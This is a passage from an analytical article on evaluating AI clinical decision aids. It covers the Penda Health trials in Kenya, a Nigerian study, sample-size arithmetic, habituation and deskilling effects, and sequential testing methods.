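| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The main result is that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error, by the physicians' standard, fell from about 57% to 49%.

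The effect on diagnosis and treatment was much weaker in the first month, before the coaching, and could have been zero. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the improvement. But during that month Penda was also speeding up the software and adjusting the prompt, and clinicians were getting used to the tool, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed. Chance may also have played a part, since a rough calculation from the published intervals gives P ≈ 0.07 for the difference between the two periods in the effect on treatment errors.

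Two of the physicians rated each of 1,387 visits, and they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their kappa was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement that affects both groups equally tends to hide part of a real effect, so it cannot explain the reductions. A preference for fuller notes could explain some of them, because AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A rater who sees only the notes will assume that a clinician didn't ask a question if it isn't written down.

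The model raters mostly found larger reductions than the physicians did. They may have been better judges, since they agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. Korom and colleagues offer another explanation, Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The clinicians had revised their notes until one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, no longer flagged problems, and two other OpenAI models then graded the notes.

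OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of the researchers work there. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could have biased the result, but a trial with a more independent sponsor would still deserve more weight, particularly if it judged care from more than the notes.

The physicians' ratings can also be used to check the left-in-red rate. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits in which the last review of the treatment was red, 54% of those in which it was yellow and 34% of those in which it was green. Diagnosis and history-taking showed the same pattern, but for tests the error rate was about 30% whichever colour came last. The left-in-red rate therefore reflects the errors physicians found in three of the four categories, though they still found a serious fault in about a third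 of the treatments last rated green.

Patients did about equally well whether or not their clinician had the tool. In Penda's follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had it said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = 0.23). About 6% of each group came back to Penda for an unplanned visit.

### Patients' results in the 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patients' results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

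The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unexpected need for emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from an independent panel then judged each reported event. The researchers lost track of only 90 patients, whereas Penda's routine calls had missed most patients.

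Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant. The interval is compatible with the tool preventing almost half of all failures or causing a few more.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The tool looks slightly harmful in the raw percentages, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but helpful after adjustment, with a ratio of 0.77. Clinicians with the tool saw most of their patients at the Zimmerman clinic (1,088, compared with 90 at the Pipeline clinic), while those without it saw more at Pipeline (585, compared with 401 at Zimmerman).

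In an invented example, a tool lowers the failure rate by one percentage point in each of two clinics of similar size, but the first clinic has sicker patients and most of the clinicians with the tool. Pooling the two clinics could therefore make the tool look less effective than it is, or even harmful.

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 20 of 400 (5%) | 44 of 1,100 (4%) |
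| Healthier patients | 12 of 600 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Both together | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.75%) |

The combined figures reverse the result because most of the tool's patients came from the clinic where treatments fail more often anyway. Combining data from different weeks of a staged release can mislead in the same way.

Agweyu and colleagues used a multilevel model, as the NYU Langone team did for its tobacco alert, to compare patients mostly with others in similar circumstances. The model's result most likely differs from the raw one because patient numbers were uneven across clinics and clinicians with different failure rates. A table of failures by clinic and clinician would show whether this is the reason.

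The adjusted figure deserves more trust, since the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. But the adjustment moved the odds ratio from 1.08 to 0.77, a larger change than the adjusted effect itself. Also adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis and other patient details moved it to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The trial found that the tool did better in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results partly repeat the main one, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's figure towards the overall average. Balancing the groups within each clinic, as Penda tried to do in the rollout, would make the result depend less on the model.

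Two other features of the trial could have affected a result this close. The researchers lost track of 61 patients with the tool and 29 without, a difference of 32 when each group had about 100 failures. The trial also began in the same clinics four days after the rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have kept habits from eleven weeks of using the tool, which would hide part of its benefit.

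### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The panel of physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which group they came from. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This agrees with the rollout study. But the researchers found hardly any change in particular decisions. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics from clinicians with the tool and 79% from clinicians without. Clinicians with the tool did not diagnose more high blood pressure or prescribe malaria drugs more accurately. Most of these comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a useful effect. Antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient in the tool group, while the model cost 4 cents per patient.

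The panel then examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe to some degree. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reported an earlier review of the 2024 version, which found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits.

Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the red alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The acceptance rate is therefore 20% or 77%, depending on whether partial acceptance counts. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. It must have considered at least 521 of the 805 partial or complete refusals unjustified, even if it also faulted all 195 cases in which clinicians fully followed the advice. The number was probably higher, since most of the advice was sound.

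One explanation for the missing benefit to patients is that clinicians left much good advice unused. The rollout had halved the left-in-red rate with coaching and personal feedback, but the trial added no incentives to follow the tool because it was meant to test ordinary use. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes another possible explanation from Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, who says that much of primary care deals with illnesses that pass without treatment. Even a real improvement in reasoning would then change few results.

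### How many patients a rare outcome needs

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. For a yes-or-no outcome, the rule of thumb given earlier, which Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, proposed for crude estimates, becomes

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *n* is the number of patients per group, *p* the average of the two groups' rates and *d* the difference between them. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the formula behind the 16. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that. The square of 1.96 + 0.84 is 7.84, and doubling it because both groups vary gives 15.7, or about 16.

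Suppose a tool cuts a 2% failure rate by a tenth, to 1.8%. Then *p* is 0.019 and *d* is 0.002, and the rule gives 16 × 0.019 × 0.981 ÷ 0.002², or about 75,000 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. With the design effect of 1.5 that Agweyu and colleagues assumed, the trial would need about 224,000 patients in total.

| Effect to detect | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients per group, before clustering |
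|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many treatment failures | 2% | 1% | 2,400 |
| A quarter fewer treatment failures | 2% | 1.5% | 11,000 |
| A tenth fewer treatment failures | 2% | 1.8% | 75,000 |
| A tenth fewer treatment errors | 57% | 51.3% | 1,200 |

Detecting the same relative improvement takes about sixty times as many patients for failures as for errors. For rare outcomes, the number of events matters more than the number of patients. Detecting a 10% relative reduction in failures requires about 1,500 failures in the control group, but the trial's control group had only 94.

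Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The rollout, which found 12.7% fewer treatment errors, gave little reason to expect so large an effect. If every failure came from a treatment error, and all errors were equally likely to cause one, failures would also fall by 12.7%, from 2% to about 1.75%. Detecting that takes about 46,000 patients per group, or 137,000 in total after allowing for the design effect. If some failures are not caused by clinicians' errors, as seems certain, the effect would be smaller and the trial would need to be larger still. The calculation is too pessimistic only if the tool prevents dangerous errors more often than harmless ones, which is what the red alerts are meant to do.

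Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure, saying a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

Deaths and hospital admissions matter more than return visits, but they are rarer. The trial recorded 14 patients with such an event in the tool group and 17 in the control group. At that rate, detecting a 10% reduction would take more than 400,000 patients per group. The sponsor, the global health organisation PATH, asked two outside academics how large the trial would have to be to detect modest differences in these events. Their simulations showed that it would need more than 100,000 patients, and the sponsor and its partners decided not to extend it.

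Analyzing only visits with a warning, as described earlier, would help less here than it does for aids that seldom give warnings. Between 45% and 50% of the control group's visits in the rollout started with a red review, so the number of patients needed per group would fall by about half, from 75,000 to roughly 35,000.

### Two ways of judging the same plans

If outcomes can't be measured, the main evidence is the quality of the decision, and the assessment of that quality depends heavily on who makes it. Reviewers who read only the notes can check whether a plan fits the recorded symptoms, but they cannot see a symptom the clinician missed. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

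Health workers with a three-year diploma examined each of 660 patients and wrote a plan, which they could revise after a language model commented on it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The plans were meant to appear in random order, but until late February a software error always showed the original first, so the researchers discarded those ratings and kept the ones from the remaining 491 visits. They also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. Because the health workers' plans never affected anyone's care, the study could not measure their effect on patients' results, but the physicians who rated the plans had examined the patients themselves.

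The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the model helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64.2% of the original plans. The share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The revised plans were slightly less likely to lack a necessary drug, but they included more tests of no clinical use.

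Three academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, mostly cases where the on-site physician had expected serious harm or a large difference between the plans. The share of plans in which they saw errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. By the on-site physicians' ratings, the drop for these patients was 3.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to address it, and the academic physicians gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues leave open who was right. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risk, while the on-site physicians may have had good reason to doubt that patients would follow a more aggressive treatment.

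The laboratory results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, were no more encouraging. The model's advice usefully led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also one that would have come back positive. It led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, and one test in each group came back positive. The advice did not significantly reduce the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions.

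The health workers did little to separate good advice from bad. The model suggested 3.75 changes per patient, 53% of which would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, as classified by another language model, GPT-5. In one case the advising model recommended confirming that a malaria test was positive before treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

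These results weaken the case that AI Consult improved care, because both Kenyan studies also measured the quality of decisions from the notes. They do not refute it, because the Nigerian study differed in several ways. According to the AEA RCT Registry, it used o1-mini, a small model from 2024. The model commented on nearly every plan at length, whereas AI Consult interrupts only for serious problems, and nobody coached the Nigerian health workers. They may also have been less careful with the plan because they knew it would not reach the patient.

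### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

A process measure records what staff did, such as whether they gave the right drug, and an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. A process measure is enough if other research has already shown that the process improves the outcome. The influenza alert at NYU Langone is an example. Vaccine trials have established that the vaccine prevents influenza, so a hospital testing such an alert only needs to count vaccinations. Nobody has established a similar link for the completeness of a clinician's notes.

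The measure should also come from a source that the tool does not influence. The left-in-red rate does not, because the tool does the grading. The rate is a good way to find clinicians who do not see or read the warnings, but once Penda had ranked clinicians by it, a drop could mean better care or just notes that the model graded more favorably. Filled prescriptions and laboratory results are harder to improve by writing longer notes. A fraud team has the same choice between counting the alerts its analysts closed and measuring the money the bank recovered.

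If a measure counts only omissions, a tool will score better by doing more of everything. The Nigerian researchers counted the patients with symptoms of anaemia who got a test, but also the tests that came back negative. If they had counted only those patients, the 27 additional tests would have looked like progress.

Outcomes can also mislead, especially when they depend on what patients want. In the rollout study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who came for an antibiotic and got one may have been satisfied. If a clinic measured failure by visits to competitors, a tool that stopped needless prescriptions would appear to harm its patients.

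Most teams can practically use a process measure with a proven link to results as the main metric, and the rare outcome as a guardrail. They then need the outcome data only to show that the tool does no serious harm, but even this can be hard, as the Kenyan trial illustrates. Its adjusted estimate runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which would reassure most clinics. The raw percentages give a range from about 4 fewer to 7 more, even before allowing for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues had set no limit in advance for an acceptable increase, and they warn against reading their result as proof that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. A team therefore has to decide in advance both the largest increase it will accept and which analysis will count.

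## Does the effect last once people are used to the tool?

Both Kenyan studies covered only about three months of use. Over longer periods, clinicians may learn which of an AI decision aid's warnings to trust, or they may stop checking whether its advice is right, or stop reading it. They may also get worse at working without the aid. A single average for the whole A/B test combines the effects of all these changes.

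### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes by comparing four situations that a decision-maker could be in at a given moment. The person may never have had the tool, may be getting it now for the first time, may have had it for every case so far, or may have had it until now and just lost it. Suppose that after six months, doctors in these situations would decide correctly in 70%, 76%, 73% and 66% of cases. If Y stands for the average result in each situation, the four effects are:

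| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Y(always had it) − Y(never had it) | 73 − 70 = +3 |
| Immediate (δ) | Y(first use) − Y(never had it) | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(always had it) − Y(first use) | 73 − 76 = −3 |
| Skilling (λ) | Y(just lost it) − Y(never had it) | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The result at first use cancels out when the immediate and habituation effects are added, so

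τ = δ + Δ

In the example, the tool adds 6 points for a newcomer, and familiarity reduces this by 3, leaving 3. The negative skilling effect means the doctors now decide worse on their own than if they had never used the tool. A positive effect would mean they had learned from the tool.

The signs of the first three effects suggest what to do about a tool:

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning |
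|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Helps at once, and more with use |
| + | − | + | Helps at once, and less with use, but still helps |
| + | − | − | Helps at first, but does harm by now |
| − | + | + | Does harm at first, but helps by now |
| − | + | − | Does harm at first, and less with use, but still does harm |
| − | − | − | Does harm at once, and more with use |

If the harm comes first and the benefit later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise on realistic cases first, or making the tool easier to learn. If the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where it is most likely to help. The signs do not show why a benefit fades. Users may be following the advice blindly or ignoring it, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing them. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues,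 2026) combined software records from eight months of visits at Penda Health in 2024 with the views of 42 staff members.

A tool's effect can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with familiarity. Suppose the global effect falls from 6 points in the first month to 3 in the sixth. If doctors who first get the tool in month six gain 6 points, as the first users did, habituation explains the whole fall. If these newcomers gain only 3 points, habituation is zero and something else has changed, such as the patients or the doctors' own experience. In symbols, the change since the start is

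τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

Few trials collect the data needed to answer this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people made repeated decisions. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or carried over after the advice stopped. An AI research tool first read each paper, and one of the researchers then corrected its answer to this question in 36 cases, so the count may be slightly off.

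Many of the trials were also too short to show much change. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, as many as a busy fraud analyst might make in a morning. Three quarters of the trials took place in artificial settings.

### Why randomising cases misleads when reliance grows

Of the 274 trials, 52 randomised individual decisions. This design risks contamination and also gives people less practice with the tool than they would get after a full launch, so their habits develop less.

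Wang and Baiocchi show the consequence with a simple model of growing automation bias. Let the tool raise a doctor's agreement with its advice by 0.05 (5 percentage points) at first use, and by up to another 0.20 as the doctor gets used to it:

rise in agreement = 0.05 + 0.20 × *S*

Here *S* is the share of the doctor's recent cases that came with advice, computed as a running average. If every case comes with advice, *S* approaches 1 and agreement rises by 0.25. If the test shows advice in half the cases, *S* settles around 0.5 and agreement rises by only 0.15.

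In this model doctors follow right and wrong advice equally readily. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the long-run results per 100 cases with advice are:

| | Test with advice in half of cases | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Additional agreement with the advice | 15 | 25 |
| Additional correct decisions | 12 | 20 |
| Additional mistakes copied from the tool | 3 | 5 |
| Net gain | 9 | 15 |

The test underestimates the benefit by 6 points, but it also underestimates how many mistakes people copy from the tool. A hospital with a guardrail of four additional mistakes per 100 cases would approve the tool based on the test, then exceed the guardrail after launch.

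These are long-run figures, and a short test would find an even smaller effect. If each new case makes up a tenth of the running average *S*, a test with 28 cases per doctor would find an average rise in agreement of about 0.12, less than half of the eventual 0.25.

Alert fatigue distorts the test in the other direction. In a second model, agreement drops each time a user sees wrong advice. Suppose the tool is right 75% of the time and raises agreement by 0.15 at first use, but fatigue would reduce that gain to 0.05 under full use. A test with advice in half of the cases would expose users to half as much wrong advice, so it would measure a gain of 0.10. For tools that are better than guessing, this error is largest when the advice is right 75% of the time. The model assumes that users quickly learn whether the advice was wrong, which is realistic for an analyst who can look up a payment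 but less so for a judge.

A team that has to randomise cases can reduce the problem by showing advice in more of them. With advice in 90% of cases, the first model gives a rise of 0.23, close to the true 0.25. But the control group is then small, so the test needs about 2.8 times as many cases for the same precision.

The team can divide the net gain by the additional agreement to see whether people are also getting better at choosing which advice to follow. A rise in this quotient over time means they are. In the table, it is 0.6 in both columns (9 ÷ 15 and 15 ÷ 25), because the doctors follow more advice without choosing it any better.

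An earlier analysis of the Dane County bail trial, which also randomised cases, found no evidence of carry-over from one decision to the next. But Wang and Baiocchi point out that its check may have been too weak to detect any.

### Late starters and early stoppers

Randomising doctors instead of cases avoids this bias. The doctors with the tool have it for every case, so comparing them with the others measures the global effect. But this comparison cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation, because after the first day no doctor in the test is using the tool for the first time.

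Wang and Baiocchi solve this with a stepped double wedge design. They randomly assign decision-makers to always have the tool, never have it, gain it at different times, or lose it at different times. The design adds the group that loses the tool to the stepped wedge trial already familiar in hospitals, in which sites receive a new treatment one after another.

Suppose a hospital group with 100 doctors runs the design for five months. Wang and Baiocchi derive the split that keeps the total error of the four estimates smallest in the worst case. By their formula, about 15 doctors never have the tool, 12 have it throughout, 42 start in months two to five, and 30 stop in those months. The fifth month then offers these comparisons:

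| Effect | Doctors compared in month five |
|---|---|
| Global | 12 who always had the tool and 15 who never did |
| Immediate | 12 who have just started and 15 who never had it |
| Habituation | 12 who always had it and 12 who have just started |
| Skilling | 9 who have just stopped and 15 who never had it |

The groups in the double wedge are small. An ordinary test that randomises doctors would use all 100 to estimate the global effect every month. The double wedge uses 83 in month two and only 27 in month five, because doctors who have switched no longer count towards that estimate.

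Suppose each doctor sees 90 cases a month, the outcome occurs in about half of them, and one doctor's cases are as similar to each other as in the antibiotic example (ρ = 0.05). In month five, the smallest detectable global effect would be about 7 percentage points with the ordinary test and about 13 with the double wedge. The smallest detectable skilling effect would be about 15 points. Pooling the months would lower these figures, but a hospital of this size would still miss a moderate loss of skill.

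Randomising cases gives a biased but precise estimate of the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to find how many decision-makers the double wedge needs to have a smaller overall error. In the automation-bias model, it needs about 175 with the 0.20 shift used above, about 830 with a shift of 0.10, and about 3,700 with 0.05. In the alert-fatigue model, it needs more than 5,800 even with the largest shift they tried. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers, so most teams could not justify the design for the global effect alone. They would need a strong reason to expect behaviour to change, for example from a pilot study.

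The design is also awkward to run. The software has to store a schedule for each doctor and track where they are in it. Doctors talk to each other, so those on different schedules may have to work at different sites. Taking the tool away from 30 doctors who have come to depend on it may put patients at risk, and the hospital would have to watch those doctors' results closely.

### How web companies measure learning

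Web companies had a similar problem with advertisements, which users may learn to ignore. Wang and Baiocchi describe two designs for measuring this learning, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang published in 2015.

In a *post-period* design, one group gets the new version for some weeks while the other keeps the old one. Then both groups get the same version, and any remaining difference comes from what the first group learned. If both get the new version, the difference between experienced and first-time users is the habituation effect. The late starters in the double wedge allow the same comparison. If both get the old version, the difference is the skilling effect.

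The *cookie-cookie-day* design, named after the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, compares two groups of users. One group sees the new version every day. The other is a different set of users each day, who see it for that day only. The difference between the groups on any date is the habituation effect. Since both groups see the same version on the same day, holidays or news events affect them equally.

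A design that needs first-time users every day works well on a website with millions of visitors, but a hospital with 100 doctors that needed ten a day would run out in ten days. The post-period design is more practical for a decision aid, because a hospital often wants to give the tool to the control group after a successful test. If the hospital does this on a fixed date and keeps recording for a month, it can compare the new users with the doctors who have had the tool all along. The extra cost is small, and the hospital doesn't have to take the tool away from anyone.

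### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors judge the quality of their work partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

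In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, the centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, across 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

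A loss that large within three months would be alarming, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients, season or workload may explain part of it. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for other measured factors. The confidence interval for the raw drop is probably too narrow, because it does not appear to account for only 19 doctors having done all the colonoscopies.

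The fall was steeper in centres that started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good first three months will tend to fall back towards its average in the next three.

The study drew published letters, including one from Levartovsky and Kopylov and another from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then reported new data, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, on 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found a polyp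 of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. After the inexperienced doctors lost the tool, their combined detection rate kept more than half of its gain, mostly because doctors with higher rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies. Some of those with low rates did only 14 to 25 in the last phase, while one with a high rate did 132. If every doctor had gone back to their original rate, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%. In the researchers' model, which allows for differences between doctors, there was no significant change, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced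 doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

So the Norwegian study found neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss. But its interval for experienced doctors includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, not much smaller than the drop in the Polish study. It also had no group of doctors who never used AI. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart, and the improvement normally expected from practice over that time could have hidden some deskilling.

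Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian study would also have missed a loss that lasted only the first twenty examinations, because it averaged over the whole phase. The two studies counted different things, and the Polish measure includes small adenomas, which doctors may be more likely to overlook once they are used to a marker on the screen.

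A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in 2026, followed doctors for three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster than before. A commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may improve for many reasons over three years, and the study cannot separate these from the effect of AI.

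These results leave open whether AI causes a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some doctors the software for six months, taking it away, and comparing their next hundred examinations, in order, with those of doctors who never had it. Penda's rollout also cannot show whether its clinicians learned anything lasting when their first drafts began to trigger fewer red warnings, because nobody took the tool away.

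Deskilling would also distort any comparison that withholds the tool from random cases, including a holdback. The Polish centres withheld it in this way. If detection with AI had stayed at 28.4% while unaided detection fell to 22.4%, comparing the two would have shown a six-point benefit from AI, although patients were no better off than before the centres bought it. Of the four effects, such a comparison measures roughly τ − λ, so any loss of skill makes the tool look better. A holdback of doctors who have never used the tool avoids this.

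### When people stop opening the tool

A tool can also lose its effect because people stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models. For four weeks, doctors in one of two parallel emergency units of a large hospital could use it, and the study followed 1,138 patients across both. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Doctors' use still fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

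The odds that a doctor opened the tool also fell by 28% with every hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 47% after three hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use over the study to tiredness during shifts, but the decline over weeks and the decline within shifts are probably separate problems. Every week includes both early and late shift hours, so tiredness cannot explain a decline from one week to the next unless shifts got longer or busier. The decline over weeks suggests that the novelty wore off, or that doctors decided the tool was not worth the time. The decline within shifts may also reflect crowding or the time of day. The odds of doctors opening the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have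 kept using it where they found it useful.

If doctors stop using the tool because they are busy late in the shift, the hospital could make it quicker to use or have it open automatically for the cases that need it most. If they have lost interest, the hospital should first ask them why. A team can distinguish these causes by plotting recorded use against the hour of the shift, separately for each week.

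Falling use shrinks the average benefit per case even if the advice stays just as good. If a tool adds 10 correct decisions per 100 cases in which a doctor opens it, and none in the others, it adds 6.8 per 100 cases at 68% use and 3 at 30%. When use is falling, a four-week average would overstate the benefit to expect in the fifth week. The last week's result would be a better guide, but it uses only a quarter of the cases, so a reliable estimate would need a longer test.

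## How can results be checked every day without raising false alarms?

A team running a longer test will want to see the results before the test ends, in case the new version is harming patients or is so good that waiting is wasteful. After launch, the team will want to keep checking that the AI decision aid still works. But ordinary P values and confidence intervals assume that the analyst looks at the data once, at a time fixed in advance.

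### What repeated looks do

Even in an A/A test, results fluctuate as cases come in, and every extra look is another chance to catch them at an extreme. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall risk of a false positive for someone who tests at the 5% level at every look:

| Looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
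| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* traces the figures to Armitage, McPherson and Rowe in 1969. Ten separate experiments would give a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. Checking one experiment ten times gives a lower risk because each check reuses the earlier data. If the checks continue with no end date, the risk rises towards 100%.

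A Bayesian dashboard can still raise false alarms when results are checked every day. Many testing platforms show the probability that the new version is better and let users stop at 95%. Spotify pointed out in 2026 that most of these platforms start by assuming every effect size is equally likely, which makes the calculation equivalent to an ordinary one-sided test.

### Planned looks

The oldest remedy is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. Pocock calculated that the overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5% if the analyst requires P < 0.029 at each of two looks, 0.016 at each of five, or 0.011 at each of ten. In his example, a lymphoma trial with five looks, tumours had shrunk by the last look in 53% of patients on one drug combination and 34% on the other. The P value was 0.04, above the 0.016 threshold, so Pocock judged the difference interesting but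 inconclusive.

Other boundaries keep most of the 5% for the end. These are the P values that three common ones require in a test with three looks, converted from the critical values in *Sequential Analysis*:

| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.048 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits a hospital that mainly wants protection against a disaster, because it stops a test early only for very large effects and leaves the threshold at the last look almost the same as in an ordinary test. In 1983, Lan and DeMets made such designs more flexible with the alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% false-alarm risk may be used by each stage. If a look comes late, the analyst recalculates the thresholds. The decision to look must not depend on the results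 so far.

Stopping a test early for success exaggerates the measured effect. The antibiotic test described earlier needed 1,536 patients per group to detect a drop of 5 percentage points. After a third of the patients, the observed drop must be about 10.6 points to cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. If the true drop is 5 points, every test that stops for success at that point will report at least twice the real benefit.

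Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, applied a design of this kind to data from about 2,000 online experiments at Meta. Each day from the fifth onwards, they calculated the probability that the test would succeed at its planned end. Their rule was to launch the version if this probability was high enough and abandon it if it was low enough. Experiments took 8.0 days on average instead of 14, though some could run for 17. The design allowed a 10% false positive rate, which is high for a medical tool.

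Meta's users return every day, so each day adds less new information than the last. If every pair of daily results has a correlation of 0.1, 14 days give only about as much information as six independent days. Perini and colleagues correct for this using correlations from past A/A tests. Tests of a decision aid have the same problem, because the same doctors use it every day.

The rule works only if teams follow it. If a team keeps collecting data after a signal to abandon a version, that version gets more chances to succeed by luck.

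### Testing by betting

Checking results at planned times requires a planned end to the test. Another approach, which Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) call testing by betting in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, allows a check after every case, with no end date.

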